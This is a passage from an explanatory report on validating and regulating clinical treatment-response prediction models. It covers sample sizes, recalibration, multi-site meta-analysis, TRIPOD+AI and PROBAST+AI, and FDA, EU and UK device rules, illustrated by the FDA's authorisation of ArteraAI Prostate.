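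Weaker models need to be tested on more patients, because their predictions cover a narrower range. At an AUC of 0.65, the shortcut gives about 2,900 patients. Rare outcomes also require more patients. Riley and colleagues calculated that 9,835 were needed to test a model of heart valve failure, which affected 1.8% of patients.

By this standard, Coutts and colleagues' groups of 594 and 323 patients and the 356 later patients in the Stockholm clinic's test were too few to estimate the slope precisely. Researchers also have to allow for missing outcomes. If a quarter of patients have no final score, as in the five schizophrenia trials, the clinic has to enrol 1,600 to have 1,200 with usable data. Enrolling more people doesn't remove the bias if those who drop out differ from those who stay.

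### What to do when calibration fails

The clinic can adjust the model's intercept, adjust both its intercept and slope, refit the model, or reject it. The first two options use quantities the test has already estimated, so the sample sizes above are a reasonable guide to how much data they need.

| Choice | When it is suitable | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | Predictions are all too high or all too low | Predictions and outcomes for about 400 patients |
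| Adjust the intercept and slope | Predictions are also too extreme or too cautious | About 1,200 patients with a wide range of predictions |
| Refit the weights | Some predictors work differently here | For 33 predictors, about 1,000 to 1,900 patients, plus others for a new test |
| Reject the model | Ranking is poor and there are too few data to refit | About 400 patients, to measure the AUC |

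(The figures for refitting assume 10 to 20 responders per predictor and a 34% response rate.)

To adjust both the intercept and the slope, the clinic puts each patient's predicted log-odds into the calibration equation. Suppose α is −0.6 and β is 0.7. A prediction of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which become −0.6 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 0.37, or a probability of 59%. A prediction of 30% becomes 23%, and a prediction of 10% becomes 11%. Patients now need an original prediction of at least 57% to reach the 40% threshold.

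Neither adjustment changes how the model ranks patients, as long as the slope is positive. Adjusting the intercept would raise the net benefit of the second model in the table of policies from 0.03 to 0.10, because its ranking was already good. It would not help the third model, which is already well calibrated but whose predictions barely separate responders from non-responders. If the slope is close to zero, recalibration gives every patient roughly the average response rate, and the clinic might as well use that rate without the model.

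A correction can overfit too, especially in a small sample, so the clinic should check the adjusted model on later patients.

### Baselines and subgroups

A model is worth using only if it predicts better than a simpler baseline. The obvious baseline for remission in schizophrenia is a model that uses only initial severity, while for the Stockholm clinic it was the patient's diagnosis. Researchers should fit the baseline to the same training data as the main model, leave it unchanged after that, and compare both on the same new patients.

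Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind that exposed a serious flaw in a neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched the patients on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the request. The network had relied largely on information about how the hospital handled the patient, which could easily change at another hospital.

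Confirming a small improvement takes many patients. Pavlou and colleagues calculated that, with a 10% outcome rate, it takes more than 4,500 patients to detect an AUC 0.03 above a fixed target of 0.72. Comparing two models on the same patients usually takes fewer, because chance affects both models similarly.

Riley and colleagues also recommend checking accuracy in important subgroups, such as those defined by sex, ethnic group or region. Balanced accuracy is not enough, because it doesn't show the direction of the errors. In Coutts and colleagues' first-episode model, 73.5% of the mistakes in women were wrong predictions of non-remission, compared with 56.9% in men. With only 114 mistakes, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). If it is real, a clinic using the model would be too pessimistic about women more often than about men, and might move women to stronger drugs they didn't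 need. An O/E for each sex would show this bias directly.

Subgroups need their own sample size calculation. If 30% of the clinic's 1,200 test patients were men, the interval for their slope would run from about 0.73 to 1.27.

### Combining results from several sites

When researchers test a model at several hospitals, they can combine the results in a random-effects meta-analysis. This method assumes that the true AUC varies between hospitals with standard deviation τ, and that each hospital's estimate also contains sampling error, measured by its standard error (SE). Each hospital's weight in the average is 1/(τ² + SE²), so large hospitals count for more, but not in full proportion to their size.

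Suppose six hospitals find AUCs of 0.79, 0.76, 0.73, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.58, each with a standard error of 0.03.

1. The standard errors are equal, so the average is simply 0.70.
2. The variance of the six results is 0.0059. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.03² = 0.0009 leaves τ² = 0.0050.
3. The variance of the average is 0.0059/6 = 0.0010, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.76.
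4. The 95% prediction interval for a new hospital is 0.70 ± 2.78 × √(0.0050 + 0.0010), or 0.48 to 0.92. (The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because six hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ.)

The confidence interval looks reassuring about the average hospital. For a seventh hospital, the relevant range is the prediction interval, which includes an AUC of 0.5, meaning no ability to rank patients. This interval is wide partly because there are so few hospitals. If 30 hospitals had shown the same spread, it would run from about 0.55 to 0.85.

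Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries.

| Measure | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
| O/E | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 |

The model would probably rank patients usefully in a new hospital, but its probabilities could be badly wrong. It might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. Each hospital would have to make its own correction, because even after correcting every prediction for the average error, the interval for the ratio of predicted to actual deaths would still run from about 0.35 to 2.9. The calibration slope is more consistent, and its whole interval is below 1, so the predictions are likely to be too extreme in any new hospital.

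### Whether a model can ever be called validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals. In American veterans' hospitals, models predicting kidney injury kept an AUC of about 0.75 from 2003 to 2012 but increasingly overestimated the risk.

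Van Calster and colleagues regard a single external test as a snapshot of a model's performance. They also question some journals' requirement that every new model be externally validated, since researchers may choose the one dataset in which their model does well. Collins and colleagues add that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use.

In repeated local testing, an approach associated with Youssef and colleagues (2023), each hospital tests a model before using it and keeps checking it afterwards. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, describes growing calls for this approach. It is attractive because a hospital needs to know how well the model works in its own patients, and good results elsewhere can't show that if the prediction interval is wide.

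Local testing also has limits. A clinic that treats 500 people a year would need more than two years to collect 1,200 patients. Local results are weak evidence of how well a model will work at another hospital, and a developer needs some evidence before asking any hospital to try the model.

Later work mostly rejects a choice between the two. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed, but agrees that no tool is ever fully validated and that tests have to be repeated. It also warns that testing is harder once a tool is in use.

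*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes matching the test to the planned use. A hospital that wants a model only for itself can test it on its own later patients, then run it silently on current patients, without showing clinicians the predictions. A model for many hospitals also needs tests across institutions.

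Van Calster and colleagues themselves recommend a local test before a model goes into use, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. How much local evidence a hospital needs depends on the model's results elsewhere. If the model has ranked patients well and had a stable slope at many similar hospitals, a new hospital mainly has to check the average prediction. That takes about 400 patients, or ten months for a clinic that treats 500 a year. If results have varied widely, or come from only two or three places, the hospital needs the full test.

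## What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

A clinic can't judge a treatment-response model if the paper describing it leaves out who the patients were or how the researchers tested it. Reporting guidelines are meant to prevent such omissions. Tools for judging bias help readers decide whether to believe the results, but only the law can keep a poor model off the market.

| Document | Purpose | Who can enforce it |
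|---|---|---|
| Reporting guidelines (TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI) | A complete account of the study | Journals and funders, if they choose to |
| Tools for judging bias (PROBAST+AI) | A judgement of whether the results are believable and relevant | Nobody, though reviewers can discount a study that does badly |
| Medical device law | Permission to sell the product | Regulators and courts |
| Regulators' guidance | An explanation of how the regulator interprets the law | Nobody directly, but a company that departs from it still has to obey the law |

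### What authors should report

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that any paper developing or testing a prediction model should cover. Several concern how well the model might work in new groups of patients. Authors should report:

- where the training and test data came from, why they chose them and how representative they are
- the number and location of the centres, the entry criteria and the treatments patients received
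- how the training and test data differ in setting, entry criteria, predictors and outcome
- whether and how they examined differences in performance between hospitals or countries
- performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups

Such details can expose errors like the mislabelled trial in Chekroud and colleagues' study.

Under the checklist by Collins and colleagues, authors have to report results for separate hospitals only if they examined them. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist doesn't prescribe methods or measure quality. A paper could follow every item even if its model was useless and had been tested on 40 patients.

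Two related guidelines apply once clinicians start to see the predictions. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical use, including safety and how people work with the software. CONSORT-AI covers reports of clinical trials, including the algorithm's version, how its output contributed to decisions and what errors it made. Information about use was essential for interpreting the AID-ME antidepressant trial, because clinicians soon stopped opening the predictions.

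### How reviewers judge bias and relevance

PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of the checklist that Meehan and colleagues used to rate psychiatric models. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For example, reviewers ask whether the test sample was large enough and whether the researchers avoided data leakage.

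An answer of "no" signals a possible problem but doesn't automatically mean a high risk of bias. Reviewers weigh the answers and rate the risk of bias in the test as low, high or unclear. They separately rate applicability, which is how well the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

Suppose a company offers a general clinic a model trained on data from a single antipsychotic trial. The trial enrolled 600 adults aged 18 to 65 at 20 research hospitals and excluded anyone with a drug or alcohol problem. The model uses 12 predictors to estimate the chance of remission after four weeks. Its AUC in nested cross-validation was 0.70.

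| What the clinic checks | What it finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria (TRIPOD+AI) | Nobody over 65 or with a drug or alcohol problem | The model has learned nothing about many of the clinic's patients |
| Treatments (TRIPOD+AI) | Everyone took the same drug | It can't help to choose between drugs |
| Differences between hospitals (TRIPOD+AI) | The authors didn't examine them | The AUC may vary widely between hospitals |
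| Risk of bias (PROBAST+AI) | Low | The AUC is believable for similar patients in similar hospitals |
| Applicability of participants (PROBAST+AI) | High concern | The AUC may not hold in this clinic |
| Applicability of predictors (PROBAST+AI) | High concern, because the trial used trained raters and the clinic has none | The same patient might get a different prediction |

The model is rated at low overall risk of bias even though nobody has tested it outside the trial. Moons and colleagues allow this rating without external validation if the training dataset was large, the internal validation was adequate and the other areas raise no concern. This makes sense, because risk of bias concerns whether the AUC is right for the patients the study set out to represent. A clinic that looked only at this rating could easily mistake it for evidence that the model will work there.

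These judgements also depend on good reporting. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of the tool because many studies lacked the details that PROBAST+AI requires. According to the review, a full assessment would probably have measured mainly how poorly the studies were reported.

### When a model counts as a medical device

#### United States

Software intended to help treat a disease is generally a medical device in the United States, but a 2016 law exempts some tools for health professionals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance from January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

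1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals such as heart tracings, or patterns such as genetic sequences.
2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

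A model that analyzes brain scans is therefore a device, while one that uses symptom ratings might not be. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption.

Software that gives a specific instruction fails the third condition, but FDA says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease. FDA might treat the imagined antipsychotic model the same way, but it gives no example of a model that predicts remission on a drug.

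FDA gives two other examples of programs that rank approved treatments, and it classifies them by what they disclose to doctors, without considering how accurate the rankings are. Both programs use the patient's diagnosis and demographics, along with the results of earlier clinical studies. The one for depression is a device because doctors can't see the full study reports or which studies best match their patient. The one for cancer gives doctors this information and isn't a device.

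The FDA recommends that developers describe their data well enough for doctors to judge whether the patients resemble their own. It also recommends that developers report validation results and identify groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites still counts as a device, partly because doctors can't tell whether the training and validation data were independent. A developer could follow these recommendations and disclose that its model has never been tested outside one trial, leaving the doctor to decide whether that was good enough.

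This is still the position in late 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made AI a guidance priority for fiscal year 2027.

#### European Union

EU device law covers software that its manufacturer intends for the prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease, so it normally covers commercial treatment-response models. The law has no general exemption for software that shows doctors the basis for its output. Software whose output informs treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it before sale.

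Hospitals can build and use their own software under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. The Stockholm internet clinic might be able to use its own model this way, but the full requirements would apply if it sold the model to other clinics.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. In 2026 the EU postponed these requirements. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into or sold as regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

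Device law applies in the meantime. It is less certain how much the AI Act will eventually add, because the 2026 changes were also meant to reduce double regulation (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*).

#### United Kingdom

British device law, which developed from older EU directives, covers software intended for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, but its definition doesn't mention prediction. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally regards decision-support software as a device if it applies an algorithm to a patient's data rather than just displaying information. A model that helps doctors choose a treatment would therefore normally count as a device. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

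The MHRA, FDA and Health Canada have also published joint, non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles address several of the problems that make models fail in new patients.

#### The evidence each asks for

The American column below uses the requirements for the device class FDA created for a prostate cancer model. Requirements for other devices may differ.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
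|---|---|---|---|
| Intended population | Test data must represent the intended patients | Manufacturers must define the patient group; the AI Act will require data suited to the place and setting of use | Manufacturers must define the intended use; the joint principles recommend representative data |
| Independent test data | Required | The AI Act will require independent testing | Recommended in the joint principles |
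| Subgroups | Analysis of relevant groups required | The AI Act will require results for specific groups where appropriate | Recommended in the joint principles |
| Updates | FDA can approve planned changes in advance; other major changes need a new submission | Major changes need a new assessment; the AI Act will exempt changes assessed in advance | Major changes may need a new assessment; the joint principles support planning them in advance |
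| Monitoring | Companies must report serious harm | Manufacturers must monitor devices in use; the AI Act will add monitoring of AI performance | Manufacturers must monitor devices in use and report serious incidents |

"Independent" doesn't necessarily mean from another hospital or country, so a product can meet this requirement without a test of its transportability.

### What FDA accepted for a prostate cancer model

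In July 2025, FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which analyses images of biopsy tissue to estimate the risk that a man's prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of his body or kill him within ten years (FDA, 2025). ArteraAI Prostate is related to the model that identified men who benefited from hormone therapy in a randomised trial, but its authorised uses don't include predicting who will benefit from this therapy.

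The order limits the product to men aged 55 or over whose cancer hasn't spread and who are candidates for treatment intended to cure it or for active surveillance. It requires clinical test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. The label must describe situations where the software may perform poorly, including any limitations of the data used to develop it.

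FDA's review describes the main test, which included 886 patients from three American sites.

| Model's risk category | Cancer spread within ten years |
|---|---|
| High | 28.1% |
| Low | 3.3% |
| All patients | 8.1% |

The FDA judged the differences from the overall risk to be statistically and clinically significant. But an overall risk of 8.1% means that cancer spread in only about 72 patients, and the usual rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 such patients.

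The test included only 72 African American men, so it provided much less evidence about them. Among those the model classified as low risk, the ten-year risk was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other men in that category. Even if all 72 had been in the low-risk category, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 2% to 16%. The difference could be due to chance, or the model could seriously underestimate the risk for these men. The FDA warned doctors to take the small number into account but still described the risk categories as validated in both groups.

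The FDA concluded that the software's probable benefits outweighed its probable risks. It reasoned that better risk estimates could help doctors avoid treating patients too much or too little. It didn't require a trial showing that patients live longer or have fewer side effects when doctors use the software.

The company also has advance permission to add new scanners under an agreed plan, but that permission doesn't cover retraining the model on new patients. The order's special requirements don't include regular checks that the predicted risks remain accurate, although the company must follow the general rules on reporting harm.

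In Britain, the product has UKCA certification for medical devices, according to HIT Consultant (2025). A company can therefore bring the same model to both markets, but certification isn't evidence that the model is accurate in British patients.

### What none of them requires

None of these guidelines or laws sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum number of external datasets for treatment-response models in general. They also don't require proof that using a model improves patients' health. EU device law requires a "clinical benefit", but defines this to include a positive effect on how doctors manage patients, so a manufacturer might not have to show that more patients recover.

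Regulators have good reason not to set one minimum AUC for every model. The AUC rises when patients vary more, so a fixed minimum would encourage companies to test their models on very mixed patients. Testing on such patients would be less help in meeting a requirement to outperform a simple baseline, such as initial severity.

Setting no minimum number of datasets is harder to defend for a product sold to many hospitals, because a good result on one dataset can't show how much performance varies between hospitals. But a minimum would be a crude solution, since five tests in similar hospitals may reveal less about that variation than two in very different ones.

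### Stricter rules or faster access

Moons and colleagues argue that poor methods and a lack of oversight cast doubt on the safety of prediction models, and they call the use of these models "largely unregulated". Results from studies of schizophrenia and depression support their concern.

The American exemption also relies on doctors to spot weak evidence. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. In the English trial of stratified care, clinicians usually followed the model's recommendations, although its classifications predicted recovery poorly. Doctors are unlikely to have time to read a validation study before each decision.

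Critics of stricter rules worry that such rules will keep useful tools from patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes complaints that FDA's 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in law and held back innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that when FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026, its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". They add that FDA did not first seek public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

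In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly allowed more time. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its comments are about generative AI, but the same concern applies to prediction models.

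FDA took just over eight months to authorise the prostate model, although the law sets a target of 120 days. A related breast cancer model, which FDA (2026) cleared in May, took about four and a half months. These times don't include collecting the evidence, which can take years, or show how many companies gave up before applying.

The objection about delay is strongest against requiring a randomised trial of every model, because few developers could pay for a trial large enough to detect a small benefit. It is much weaker against requiring a test on independent patients like those who will use the product. Researchers can often do this with existing records, and without it neither the company nor the clinic knows whether the predictions hold for those patients.

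A regulator could also match the requirements to the consequences of a mistake. A model that only helps a clinic decide whom to call first might need a local test and regular monitoring. One that leads doctors to withhold an effective treatment should need randomised evidence that the patients it excludes would benefit little from it.
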